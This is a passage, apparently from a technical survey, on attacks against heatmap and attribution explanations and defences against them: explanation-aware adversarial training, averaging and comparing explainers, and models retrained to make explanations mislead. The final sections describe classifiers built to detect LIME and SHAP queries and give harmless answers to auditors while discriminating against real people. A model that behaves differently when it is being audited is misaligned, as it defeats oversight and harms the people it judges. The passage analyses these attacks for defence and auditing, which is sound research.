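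Here $d$ is the distance between the attacked and the clean explanation, and $\lambda$ weights that distance. *FAR* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2020) proposed this objective and one other for any differentiable attribution method. The other objective computes the loss on the clean image and attacks only the explanation.

An earlier method, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, known as RAR, shows how the two kinds of training are related. It applies Integrated Gradients to the loss, with the clean image as the baseline and the altered image as the endpoint, so each pixel receives a share of the change in loss. RAR penalises the sum of the absolute shares. If one drops the absolute values and sets $\lambda = 1$, the shares add up to the total change in loss, and the objective becomes

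$$\ell(x) + \max_{x'}\big[\ell(x') - \ell(x)\big] = \max_{x'} \ell(x'),$$

which is ordinary adversarial training. The difference matters when shares cancel. If one pixel adds 5 to the loss and another takes away 5, the plain sum is 0 and the absolute sum is 10. Chen and colleagues concluded that ordinary adversarial training may control explanations only weakly, although they proved that for a network with a single layer the two objectives coincide.

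Their experiments supported this. They attacked the Integrated Gradients heatmaps and measured what share of the most important pixels stayed in the top group. On photographs of flowers, the share was 8% for a normally trained network, 56% after adversarial training and 66% for the better of two RAR variants. On small pictures of clothing, the figures were 39%, 46% and 72%.

Ivankay and colleagues found similar gains on a reduced version of ImageNet. Overlap rose from 0.08 to 0.81 with adversarial training, and to 0.91 when they trained only the explanations to resist attack. The network with only its explanations trained this way also kept nearly all its accuracy on clean images (88.4% against 89.1%). But it classified almost no images correctly when its predictions were attacked, whereas the adversarially trained network still got 68% right, so making explanations stable does not by itself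 make predictions stable. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, training only the explanations reduced accuracy much more, from 89.9% to 73.7%.

Both methods are hard to optimise, because a gradient-based attribution is already a derivative and training has to differentiate it again. On images of handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues found that the ordinary loss ended near 1 while the explanation penalty was still between 10 and 20. A ReLU network has no useful second derivative, so Ivankay and colleagues used the softplus function's instead. Their measured robustness then depended considerably on the softplus parameter $\beta$. At extreme settings the second derivatives vanished and the attack found nothing, giving the false sense of security that Athalye and colleagues warned about. Ivankay and colleagues also tested with an attack that took only seven steps from each starting point.

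### Training on random changes

Attacking every training image is slow, so some defences use alterations that are faster to compute. *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* (Joo, Jeong and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called CRC, which chooses neighbouring inputs at random and adds penalties to the training loss for both the Euclidean distance and the angle between their gradients. The angle matters because a heatmap shows relative importance, which depends on the gradient's direction, not its length. Joo and colleagues reported much more robust explanations on CIFAR-10 and on 100 classes of ImageNet, without a significant loss of accuracy.

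*Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (2021) introduces ATEX, which trains a model on images altered in directions orthogonal to the gradient of its score. To first order, these changes don't affect the score, so an attacker who wants to preserve the prediction would use the same directions. However, the changes used in training are not the ones in those directions that would alter the explanation most.

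Random changes to an image can shift its heatmap far less than changes chosen by an attacker, as a rough calculation shows. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Suppose that changing any one of them by one unit shifts a given heatmap entry by one unit, and that no value may change by more than that. An attacker who chooses the sign of every change can shift the entry by 3,072 units. If the changes are uniformly random within the same limit, they mostly cancel and the typical shift is 32 units, about a hundredth as much. A network's explanations can therefore be very stable under random changes and still be vulnerable to an attacker.

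### The Karlsruhe comparison

*On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* (Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues, 2026) compared these defences under stronger attacks than the earlier studies had used. It follows the classification of attacks by Noppel and Wressnegger, who are also co-authors of this paper. The researchers trained three copies of ResNet20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 and explained their predictions with Grad-CAM. The attacker had white-box access and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. In the targeted attacks, the attacker tried to make the heatmap show a plain square.

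The researchers tuned the attack separately for each defended network, using 100 trials to find the best step size and the best balance between the attacker's two aims. They then ran it for 500 steps, because a pilot study had shown that the damage to predictions levelled off early but the attacked heatmaps kept getting closer to the square for at least 200 steps. A short attack may therefore test predictions adequately but make explanations look more robust than they are. The attack's design mattered as much as its length. One obvious version succeeded against only 23% of the explanations of undefended networks, while a better one succeeded against 99%, so a tester using the first version would have overestimated a network's robustness.

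Counting fooled heatmaps requires a cut-off for how closely a heatmap must resemble its target, such as a square. Seven annotators sorted sample heatmaps into "close" and "too distant" by majority vote. The researchers then chose the cut-off in mean squared error that best reproduced these votes, which was 0.084 for the square. The annotators agreed well on the square but less well on one of two other targets.

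The comparison covers three established forms of adversarial training. PGD-AT trains only on attacked images. TRADES trains on clean images and penalises any difference between the outputs for a clean image and its attacked copy. MART resembles TRADES but gives that penalty more weight where the network is unsure of the correct class. Hahnemann and colleagues built an explanation-aware extension of each one, marked with an X. X-PGD-AT is the same as FAR when applied to Grad-CAM. They also adapted RAR to Grad-CAM by penalising the distance between the clean and attacked heatmaps.

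The table gives their results for the targeted attack that leaves the prediction unchanged. The explanation-aware methods used this same attack in training, while ordinary adversarial training used only attacks on predictions. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Fooling rate | Distance from original heatmaps | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
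| No defence | 91.9% | 99.8% | 0 | – |
| PGD-AT | 76.1% | 0.3% | 0.044 | 91 |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 0.3% | 0.036 | 96 |
| MART | 74.6% | 0.1% | 0.047 | 95 |
| X-PGD-AT (FAR) | 71.0% | 99.9% | 0.099 | 607 |
| X-TRADES | 88.1% | 0.2% | 0.045 | 589 |
| X-MART | 83.5% | 69.2% | 0.095 | 606 |
| RAR | 87.1% | 98.3% | 0.093 | 612 |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 30.8% | 0.050 | 757 |
| CRC | 77.2% | 38.4% | 0.108 | 120 |

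Hahnemann and colleagues report that ordinary adversarial training reduced the fooling rate to 0% after rounding. ATEX and CRC let through about a third of the attacks, and FAR and RAR stopped hardly any. Ordinary adversarial training also protected the heatmaps when the attacker sought the largest possible change instead of aiming for the square. In that test, the heatmaps changed by a mean squared error of 0.329 in undefended networks, 0.017 to 0.023 with the three ordinary methods, 0.098 with ATEX, 0.175 with CRC and around 0.3 with FAR and RAR.

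The explanation-aware methods seem to have failed more because of a bad choice of training attack than because of a fault in the penalty. Training X-PGD-AT on dual attacks, which change the prediction as well as the explanation, reduced the fooling rate for prediction-preserving attacks from 99.9% to 1.3%. The same change reduced the rate from 98.3% to 0.4% for RAR and from 69.2% to almost zero for X-MART. In this study, prediction-preserving attacks pushed the image further into its correct class. Training on such images gives the classifier nothing difficult to learn, which may be why its gradients stay easy to move. Hahnemann and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

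X-TRADES complicates Hahnemann and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary adversarial training is superior. It stopped the same attack on explanations while losing 4 points of accuracy, whereas the ordinary methods lost 12 to 17. (They report losses of 5 to 22 points across all defences, but their detailed figures range from just under 4 to just over 22.) However, this X-TRADES network classified only 3% of images correctly when an attacker targeted the prediction as well as the explanation. A hospital worried only about falsified heatmaps on correct diagnoses might accept that weakness, but most users would not.

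The ordinary methods protect predictions better, but still not well. Under dual attacks they kept the fooling rate at 0.1% or less but classified only 32–38% of the images correctly, up from zero without a defence. Accuracy was about the same, 31–38%, under attacks that aimed to change the prediction and preserve the heatmap. On most of those images a reader would see a normal-looking heatmap with a wrong label, so adversarial training does not remove the dilemma that Noppel and Wressnegger described.

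A defender does not need to predict which false heatmap the attacker wants. Hahnemann and colleagues used the explanation-aware methods to train models on dual attacks whose target heatmap covered the left half of the image, then attacked the models with a target covering the right half. They also tested the reverse. The fooling rate never exceeded 1%. Ordinary adversarial training avoids the problem because it uses no target explanation.

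Ordinary adversarial training is also much faster. Explanation-aware training took roughly six times as long per epoch, mostly because each attack needed 200 steps instead of seven and had to recompute the heatmap at every step. ATEX was slower still per epoch, and it ran for 200 epochs instead of ten. At the measured speeds, ATEX would take about 42 hours in total, compared with about 15 minutes for ordinary adversarial training.

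The comparison disadvantaged some methods more than others. The researchers ran ATEX and CRC with the settings their designers had chosen for other explanation methods and did not tune either for Grad-CAM. RAR was no longer tied to Integrated Gradients, on which it had beaten adversarial training in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The two results for RAR conflict only if one expects a single ranking to hold for all explanation methods. CRC more clearly fell short of expectations, losing about 15 points of accuracy on a dataset where Joo and colleagues had reported no significant loss.

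### When stability means nothing

A model that gives the same heatmap for every image, an extreme version of the frame-highlighting network of Heo and colleagues, is perfectly stable but tells the reader nothing about any decision. A test that compares clean and attacked heatmaps from one model would give it full marks. Let $h_*$ be the heatmap of the retrained network and $\tilde x$ the attacked image. The usual measure, which Hahnemann and colleagues call vulnerability, is

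$$\mathrm{Vul} = \mathbb{E}\big[d\big(h_*(\tilde x),\, h_*(x)\big)\big],$$

and a constant heatmap makes it zero. The same trick satisfies RAR's penalty, which only compares the retrained network with itself.

Their safeguard is to go back to the network as it was before the defence. With $h_0$ for its heatmaps, they define

$$\mathrm{Fid} = \mathbb{E}\big[d\big(h_0(x),\, h_*(x)\big)\big].$$

They call this fidelity, but it is a distance, so lower is better. Suppose two two-pixel images have the original heatmaps $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. A retrained network that produces $(0.5, 0.5)$ for both has a vulnerability of 0, but its fidelity score of 0.25 shows that its heatmaps differ from the originals. In the experiments, ordinary adversarial training scored 0.036 to 0.047 (fourth column of the table). This is about an eighth of the change that an untargeted attack causes in an undefended network,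 so these methods do not achieve stability by producing the same heatmap for every image. A second measure, called deviation, compares the original network's heatmap for the clean image with the retrained network's heatmap for the attacked image, so it captures changes from both the retraining and the attack.

The score measures only how far the heatmaps have moved, not whether they describe the retrained network correctly. A network that has lost 12 points of accuracy gives different outputs for some cases, and faithful explanations of those cases should differ too.

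Explanations can also be stable because the model no longer predicts accurately. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) replaced the ReLUs of a trained ResNet-50 with a smoother function and measured a sensitivity of 0.00, the best in their comparison, but the network's accuracy had fallen to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. An explanation-robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without the model's accuracy. The β-smoothing of Dombrowski and colleagues avoids this loss of accuracy because the original network still makes the predictions.

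### How far the result reaches

The Karlsruhe study is a working paper, submitted for publication, and it covers one small dataset, one small network and one explanation method. Hahnemann and colleagues expect the findings to hold for larger datasets and networks, but they did not check because repeating the full evaluation would take about 16,320 hours of computing on data-centre graphics processors. Training and testing also used the same attack limit, 8/255, so the results provide little evidence about an attacker who changes a few pixels a lot.

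On larger photographs, Mehrpanah and colleagues found a different order among the defences. They trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet, and searched for the alteration that turned each gradient explanation furthest, on a scale from 0 to about 2. Adversarial training reduced the average from 0.61 to 0.21. Penalising the size of the gradient directly reduced it to 0.11, and training with a larger learning rate reduced it to 0.10 with no extra computation. Accuracy was 77% without a defence, 78% with adversarial training and 83% with the larger learning rate. Large steps make training unstable where the loss is sharply curved with respect to the weights, so training settles in flatter regions. They prove under idealised conditions that this flatness carries over to the inputs.

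The other main result is that training methods that steadied a transformer's gradients often failed to steady its attention weights, and could make them less steady. Attention weights record how much the network draws on each part of the image, and some heatmaps for transformers show them. A larger learning rate lets attention concentrate on a few places, and an attacker can move concentrated attention further than evenly spread attention. A developer therefore has to test the explanation method that people will see.

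All of these defences are applied during training, so, like smoothing, they depend on the developer being honest. Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) showed in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie* that a dishonest developer can make Grad-CAM show any chosen picture with almost no loss of accuracy. The fidelity measure is little help to an auditor here, because it needs a trustworthy original for comparison. If the developer supplies a manipulated original along with the retrained model, a score near zero only means that the retraining preserved the manipulation.

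## Averaging and comparing several explanation methods

An auditor who doubts a single heatmap can run several explanation methods on the same prediction. Averaging the heatmaps limits how much an attack on one method can change the result, and comparing them can expose an attack that changed only some of them. Both defences are weaker when one manipulation can change several explanations at once.

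### Averaging the heatmaps

Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, first rescale each heatmap so that its scores sum to one, because methods produce scores on different scales. They then take the mean. If method $j$ gives pixel $p$ the score $E_{j,p}$, the average over $J$ methods is

$$\bar E_p = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \frac{E_{j,p}}{\sum_q E_{j,q}} .$$

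If three methods assign 80%, 70% and 60% of the relevance in a photograph to the dog, the average is 70%. An attacker who cuts the first figure to 10% lowers the average only to 47%.

Rieger and Hansen's formal argument concerns accuracy. Assume that a pixel has a true score $t$, and that the methods give it scores $e_j$ with mean $\bar e$. Then

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_j (e_j - t)^2 = (\bar e - t)^2 + \frac{1}{J}\sum_j (e_j - \bar e)^2 .$$

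The squared error of an average of several explanation methods is never greater than the methods' average squared error, though the best single method may still be more accurate. For example, if the true score is 0.5 and three methods estimate 0.3, 0.8 and 0.7, their squared errors average 0.057, while the mean estimate of 0.6 has a squared error of 0.01. Averaging does not protect against manipulation, because the same relationship holds for manipulated scores. If an attacker pushes all three estimates to 0.1, the average is also 0.1.

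The case for robustness rests on a different claim, that an alteration which moves one heatmap will move the others less, or in other directions. A linear approximation shows how much this could help. Let $a_j$ be the vector of sensitivities of one heatmap score, under method $j$, to each input value. Suppose these vectors all have the same length and the cosine of the angle between any two of them is $\rho$. The largest change an attacker can make to the average, as a fraction of the largest change to a single method, is then

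$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (J-1)\rho}{J}} .$$

For three methods, this fraction is 0.58 if $\rho = 0$, 0.82 if $\rho = 0.5$ and 0.97 if $\rho = 0.9$. Adding methods lowers the fraction, but never below $\sqrt{\rho}$. With $\rho = 0.5$, even a hundred methods leave the attacker 71% of the original effect, so using different kinds of methods matters more than using many.

Rieger and Hansen also conjecture that averaging varied methods smooths the explanation much as SmoothGrad does, with less computation.

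Averaging does not seem to make heatmaps less faithful. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, removed segments of a photograph in the order of importance given by a heatmap and measured how quickly the network's output fell. On five ImageNet networks, the average did at least as well as each individual method. On ResNet101, it scored 81.1 and the best individual method scored 77.8. That average combined five methods, including Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, but the average in the attack experiments combined only three and included neither of these.

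### An attacker who knows the average

The main experiment averaged plain gradients, LRP and guided backpropagation in equal shares. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. The attacker knew the three methods, their shares and the weights of the image network VGG16, and altered each of 100 photographs so that its averaged heatmap would resemble the heatmap of a different image. Rieger and Hansen ran similar attacks on each method alone and on Integrated Gradients, which they left out of the average because it took thirty times as much computation.

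The heatmap columns below show how much closer the attack brought the heatmap to its target. Each figure is the attacked heatmap's score against the target minus the original heatmap's score, so zero means the heatmap got no closer. When an attack succeeds, correlation and overlap rise, while mean squared error falls because it is a distance, so a more negative error figure is worse for the defender. The last column shows how much the attack altered the image.

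| Explanation | Change in squared error (×10⁻⁹) | Change in correlation | Change in overlap of top 10% of pixels | Alteration to image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −0.92 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.0027 |
| Guided backpropagation | −3.25 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.0110 |
| LRP | −1.45 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.0047 |
| Integrated Gradients | −1.76 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.0102 |
| Average of first three | −0.89 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.0013 |

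The average did best on all three measures, though it barely beat plain gradients on squared error. Rieger and Hansen noticed that squared error poorly reflected visible changes, so correlation and overlap are better guides. By those two measures, averaging weakened the attack but did not stop it. A heatmap uncorrelated with the target before the attack would typically have ended with a correlation of 0.54.

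The attack also altered the image least when it targeted the average, about half as much as for plain gradients and an eighth as much as for guided backpropagation. Rieger and Hansen take this as further evidence of robustness. It could equally mean that the attack stopped when it could still have altered the image further, and that a longer or better-tuned attack would have changed the average more. A fair comparison would allow every attack an alteration of the same size. Hahnemann and colleagues found that an attack's success depends heavily on its design, which is a reason not to rely on a single untuned attack.

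The average did much worse when the attacker only wanted to hide evidence. In a second experiment, the attack tried to remove all relevance from a central square covering a quarter of the image. Single methods kept 1–6% of their original relevance there, and the average kept more, but still only 14%.

The 2019 paper also proposed dividing each averaged score by the methods' standard deviation at that pixel plus a constant, so that pixels on which the methods disagree count for less. Rieger and Hansen did not test this version as a defence, because the division makes the attacker's optimisation awkward and evaluation harder. Athalye and colleagues warned against mistaking that kind of difficulty for security. The division could even help an attacker hide a feature. If three methods each give a pixel 0.6 and the constant is 0.5, the adjusted score is 1.2. Pushing one method's score to zero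 lowers the plain mean by a third, but the adjusted score falls by 57% because the methods now disagree.

### Disagreement as an alarm

Comparison keeps the heatmaps separate and measures how similar they are. The auditor chooses the explanation methods and a similarity measure, applies them to cases known to be unmanipulated, and sets a threshold that few of those cases fall below. Any new case that scores below the threshold raises an alarm. With 1,000 unmanipulated cases and a tolerated false alarm rate of 5%, the auditor sets the threshold just above the 50th lowest score.

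In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) offer six measures of disagreement between explanations. They first interviewed 25 data scientists about what counts as disagreement. Most named differences in the top features, their order and their signs. All but one thought the raw values from different methods were not comparable.

Consider two explanations of one loan decision. The first gives income +0.50, debt −0.40, age +0.20, postcode +0.10 and years in work +0.05. The second gives income +0.45, age −0.35, debt −0.30, years in work +0.10 and postcode +0.02. The six measures score this pair as follows, with the first four applied to the top three features:

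| Measure | What it measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features in common | 1.00 |
| Rank agreement | Share in common and in the same position | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Share in common and with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two complete orderings | 0.80 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.80 |

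The choice of agreement measure determines which manipulations the auditor can notice. One of Krishna and colleagues' datasets, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants by seven features, including race, and they compared the top five. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and random choices would average 0.71. If a manipulation moved race from first place to last in one of two identical rankings, feature agreement would fall only from 1 to 0.8, while the rank correlation over all seven features would fall from 1 to 0.25.

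### How far an attack on one method reaches others

Comparing explanation methods can only detect an attack that fails to manipulate at least one of them. Rieger and Hansen attacked guided backpropagation on 100 images and then explained the altered images with LRP. For most images, the LRP heatmap moved much less towards the target than the guided backpropagation heatmap did. They suggest that a defender could use this by keeping the choice of method secret or choosing it at random. If an attacker prepares an image for one of four methods and the defender picks one of the four at random, the defender will pick the targeted method only a quarter of the time. This defence avoids some manipulated explanations but doesn't detect any, and it doesn't protect against an attacker who prepares for all four methods.

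The most detailed figures come from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*. Their attack makes a network misclassify an image while keeping the heatmap close to the original, so that nothing looks wrong. They built a separate version for each of four kinds of explanation method: the plain gradient, CAM, MASK and RTS. CAM, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, weights the maps in the network's last convolutional layer. MASK searches for a small region of the image that destroys the prediction when replaced with noise. RTS trains a second network to produce heatmaps directly.

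The table gives, for each explanation method, the average distance between the heatmaps of the attacked and original images on a ResNet. A small distance means that the method did not reveal the attack.

| Heatmap method | Attack on gradient | Attack on CAM | Attack on MASK | Attack on RTS | Attack ignoring explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
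| MASK | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| RTS | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that transfer is low. The attack built against gradients disturbed the CAM heatmap slightly more than an attack that ignored explanations, so an auditor using both methods would have had a chance of noticing it. However, the attack built against CAM transferred to RTS to some extent, reducing the disturbance in the RTS heatmap from 0.22 to 0.13. These figures are average distances, so they do not show what share of attacks a threshold would catch or what share of unaltered images it would flag.

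Integrated Gradients has an advantage against attacks that change the prediction, because its scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline. If an attack raises the class score by 0.8, the pixel scores must change by at least 0.8 in total. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound of this kind but caution that it may be too loose to prevent an effective attack, since a total change of 0.8 can be tiny at each pixel. Rescaling every heatmap to sum to one, as in Rieger and Hansen's average, also removes the change in the total.

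Zhang and colleagues propose using several complementary methods as a defence. They say its likely weakness is that an attacker could include all the methods in one objective, but they leave this for later work. Of these experiments, Rieger and Hansen's attack on the average comes closest to testing this. However, an attacker can move an average by changing only the heatmaps that are easiest to manipulate, whereas passing a comparison requires making every heatmap show a similar false explanation, which should be harder. How much harder depends on how similar the auditor expects unmanipulated heatmaps to be.

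### Honest methods already disagree

Explanation methods can rank features in opposite orders even for a simple, honest model, because they measure different things. For example, suppose the lending model from the first section, $f = 3 \times \text{income} - 2 \times \text{debt}$, scores an applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 4. The gradient is $(3, -2)$, which makes income more important. Another common method multiplies the gradient by the input, which gives $(3, -8)$ and makes debt more important. Both results are correct, since the gradient measures the effect of a small change in each feature, while gradient times input measures each feature's contribution to this applicant's score.

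Krishna and colleagues measured how common such disagreement is among six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that samples inputs), plain gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. On a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. On a network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top eleven words.

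For photographs, the result depended on which two methods were compared. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which both score whole regions of an image, but only 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels. Unmanipulated heatmaps from the second pair are already so unrelated that manipulating one could hardly make them less related.

Manipulation is harder to detect when agreement between methods varies widely across honest cases. Consistently low agreement is less of a problem, because the auditor can set a lower threshold. Suppose honest agreement follows a normal distribution, the threshold allows 5% false alarms, and manipulation lowers agreement by 0.3 without changing the spread. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the auditor detects 91% of manipulated cases. If it is 0.25, the auditor detects 33%. The average level of agreement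 does not affect these rates, so an auditor should choose a pair of methods whose agreement is predictable, even if it is low.

A threshold from one setting may also be wrong in another. Krishna and colleagues found stronger disagreement on a credit dataset with twenty features than on COMPAS with seven, and similar or stronger disagreement for neural networks than for logistic regression. A hospital can calibrate a check using its own classifier's explanations of past images. An auditor who suspects the developer can't do this, because a manipulated model may give manipulated explanations for every case, and a threshold based on those cases would include the manipulation in the normal range. The auditor would have to train comparable unmanipulated models and hope that their explanations disagree to a similar degree.

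People also lack a reliable way to decide which explanation to trust when methods disagree. Krishna and colleagues showed participants from universities and companies pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on when the two differed. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it. If an attacker can guess which method people will trust, manipulating that method's explanations may be enough to mislead them, even when the comparison detects a conflict.

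### Models that mislead several methods at once

Manipulating the model can affect many explanation methods at once, because most of them use gradients. Rieger and Hansen excluded model manipulation from their experiments, saying that the manipulations by Heo and colleagues carried over to every method considered. In Heo and colleagues' own results, the effect was less uniform across methods. They retrained networks so that the explanations would highlight the frame of every picture, using either LRP or Grad-CAM in the training objective, and then counted the images on which each method was fooled. The table gives the percentages for 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with all three methods computed at a late layer.

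| Retrained against | Network | Grad-CAM | LRP | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | VGG19 | 0.8 | 87.5 | 66.8 |
| LRP | ResNet50 | 42.1 | 83.2 | 81.1 |
| LRP | DenseNet121 | 35.7 | 26.6 | 88.2 |
| Grad-CAM | VGG19 | 89.2 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet50 | 97.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Grad-CAM | DenseNet121 | 81.8 | 0.4 | 92.1 |

In four of the six networks, the manipulation fooled either Grad-CAM or LRP on more than 80% of images and the other on less than 6%, so comparing the two methods could have exposed it. In another experiment, Heo and colleagues swapped the explanations for "elephant" and "fire truck" in composite images containing both. The VGG19 network trained to fool LRP fooled both LRP and Grad-CAM on about 95% of the images. Both heatmaps highlighted the same wrong object, so comparing them would not have revealed the manipulation. All of these manipulations targeted only one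 method during training, but a developer who expects a comparison has a reason to target more.

*Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) shows how a manipulation that affects two methods out of three can defeat both averaging and comparison. The researchers combined a language classifier with a small second network that had nearly constant output but large gradients at the first word of the text. The combined model made the same prediction as the original on 99% of film reviews. The plain gradient ranked the first word highest in 99.5% of reviews, up from 8.3%. SmoothGrad did so in 98.3%, up from 7.9%, and Integrated Gradients in 2.8%, up from 2.2%.

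Integrated Gradients more likely resists manipulation because of cancellation than because of the principle Wang and colleagues cite, that two models with equal outputs on all inputs should receive equal attributions. Plain gradients follow that principle too. Models with nearly equal outputs can have very different slopes, but adding up slopes along a path lets steep rises and falls cancel. Along a path from 0 to $x$, for example, the ripple $0.01\sin(1000x)$ from the first section adds at most 0.01 to Integrated Gradients. With many features, cancellation limits only the change in the total, so one feature's score can still rise if another's falls. When the researchers also flattened the original classifier's gradients, Integrated Gradients ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of reviews.

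An auditor who averaged the three methods would still have received a misleading explanation, because two of them were manipulated and only one was nearly correct. In the honest model, the first word had 6.2%, 6.0% and 3.8% of the relevance, an average of 5.3%. In the combined model it had 67.8%, 58.9% and 4.2%, an average of 43.6%.

Knowing which methods disagreed would not have helped the auditor much either. In the combined model, plain gradients and SmoothGrad agreed, and both conflicted with Integrated Gradients. Krishna and colleagues found the same pattern in unmanipulated models on COMPAS, for every model and measure they tried. On news articles, too, Integrated Gradients was the gradient-based method least correlated with the others. The auditor would need to notice that the conflict was larger than usual, which raises the calibration problems described above.

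A developer can also increase agreement deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making the amount of disagreement between explanation methods a controllable parameter of the model. This may help developers whose users are confused by conflicting explanations, but a dishonest developer could use the same control to hide manipulation from an auditor who looks for disagreement.

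### Whether a different kind of method adds independent evidence

The three methods in the average that Rieger and Hansen attacked all work backwards through the network, and two of them are variants of the gradient. Occlusion is more distinct. It covers or replaces part of an input and measures how far the output falls. Because it compares two outputs and never computes a slope, the ripple above can change its result by at most 0.02. To change it more, a developer has to alter the model's output for either the original input or the partly covered one.

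Heo and colleagues showed that their fooled heatmaps were wrong by removing pixels from photographs in the order given by a heatmap and tracking the damage to the prediction. On a DenseNet121 retrained to produce misleading Grad-CAM heatmaps, removing pixels in the order given by the false heatmap did less damage than removing them at random. Following the original network's heatmap did nearly the same damage to both networks, which indicates that the retrained one still relied on the same parts of the image. An auditor can run the comparison with random removal without access to the original network. However, the damage curves are averages over 10,000 images, so they are better evidence about a model than about any single explanation.

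Using a different kind of explanation method did not always help. In *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) retrained classifiers to reduce the apparent importance of a sensitive feature such as gender. They penalised only the gradient of the training loss with respect to that feature, but all six explanation methods they tested ranked it lower afterwards. Five of these, including the version of SHAP they used, rely on gradients, while the sixth, LIME, only queries the model. On census data for predicting income, where rank 0 is the most important and 13 the least, gender's average rank went from 3.9 to 11.4 under Integrated Gradients and from 4.4 to 10.6 under LIME. The six average ranks lay within 2.7 places of one another before retraining and within 2.1 afterwards, so a check based on disagreement about gender would have had little to detect.

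These explanations may not have been false. Dimanov and colleagues describe the models as concealing unfairness, and they found no consistent change in standard measures of fairness across ten combinations of dataset and sensitive feature. But a model can stop using gender and still treat men and women unequally by relying on other features that differ between them. The drop under LIME, which measures the response to sizeable changes in the input, suggests that the retrained models depended less on gender itself. If so, the methods agreed because they were right, and the auditor needed to examine outcomes by group instead of comparing more explanations.

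Two methods that query the model in similar ways should not count as independent checks. LIME and KernelSHAP have a rank correlation of 0.90 on photographs partly because both switch the same image regions on and off. A model that gives misleading outputs for these altered images could distort both explanations.

The choice of replacement values matters for the same reason. In the earlier model $f' = x_1 + 5x_2$, $x_2$ is zero in every real record. If LIME gave $x_2$ random values, it would exaggerate the importance of $x_2$, as the gradient does. If occlusion replaces $x_2$ with values from other real records, the replacement is always zero, so the output does not change and $x_2$ correctly gets no credit. This is harder with correlated features, because two values that are each common, such as an age of 19 and thirty years in work, can form a record unlike any real one.

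## Detecting models that behave differently on the inputs an explainer uses

Many of the altered records that LIME and SHAP send to a model are unlike real data, so a developer can build a model that detects them and returns harmless answers while still discriminating against real people. An auditor can look for this difference in behaviour or choose an explanation method that does not depend on unrealistic inputs.

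### A model with two sets of answers

LIME's altered records are easy to spot in tabular data because LIME adds random noise to every feature. A yes-or-no feature coded as 0 or 1 may become 0.4. SHAP instead replaces some of a record's values with values from a set of reference records, so each value is usually plausible even if the combination is not.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) used this difference to disguise biased models. Each disguised model combined a biased classifier, a harmless classifier and a detector that chose between them. On a version of COMPAS with 6,172 defendants, the biased classifier labelled all African-American defendants high-risk and no others, while the harmless one used a random feature unrelated to race. For every defendant in the test set, the disguised model made the same decision as the biased classifier, but LIME ranked the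 random feature first. In one explanation, the coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0 and the random feature's went from 0 to 0.42.

SHAP was harder to fool. The disguise removed race from first place for 84% of defendants, or 67% when the harmless classifier used two random features. The detector also misclassified some real people as altered records, so the developer could not apply the biased classifier to everyone. The disguised model gave the same prediction as the biased classifier for 91% of real defendants on COMPAS, and for 80% of real applicants on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants where the biased classifier used only gender.

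The trade-off follows from how much real and altered records overlap. Let $\mathrm{TV}$ be the total variation distance between their distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. A detector's balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the real records it recognises as real and the altered records it recognises as altered. No detector can have a balanced accuracy above

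$$\frac{1 + \mathrm{TV}}{2}.$$

If $\mathrm{TV} = 0.2$, the limit is 60%, so even the best detector misclassifies 40% of records, averaged over the two groups. Each error either exposes the biased classifier to the auditor or gives a real person the harmless classifier's answer. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) rebuilt these disguised models in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* and measured a balanced accuracy of 99% for detectors of LIME's records, but only 71–85% for detectors of SHAP's.

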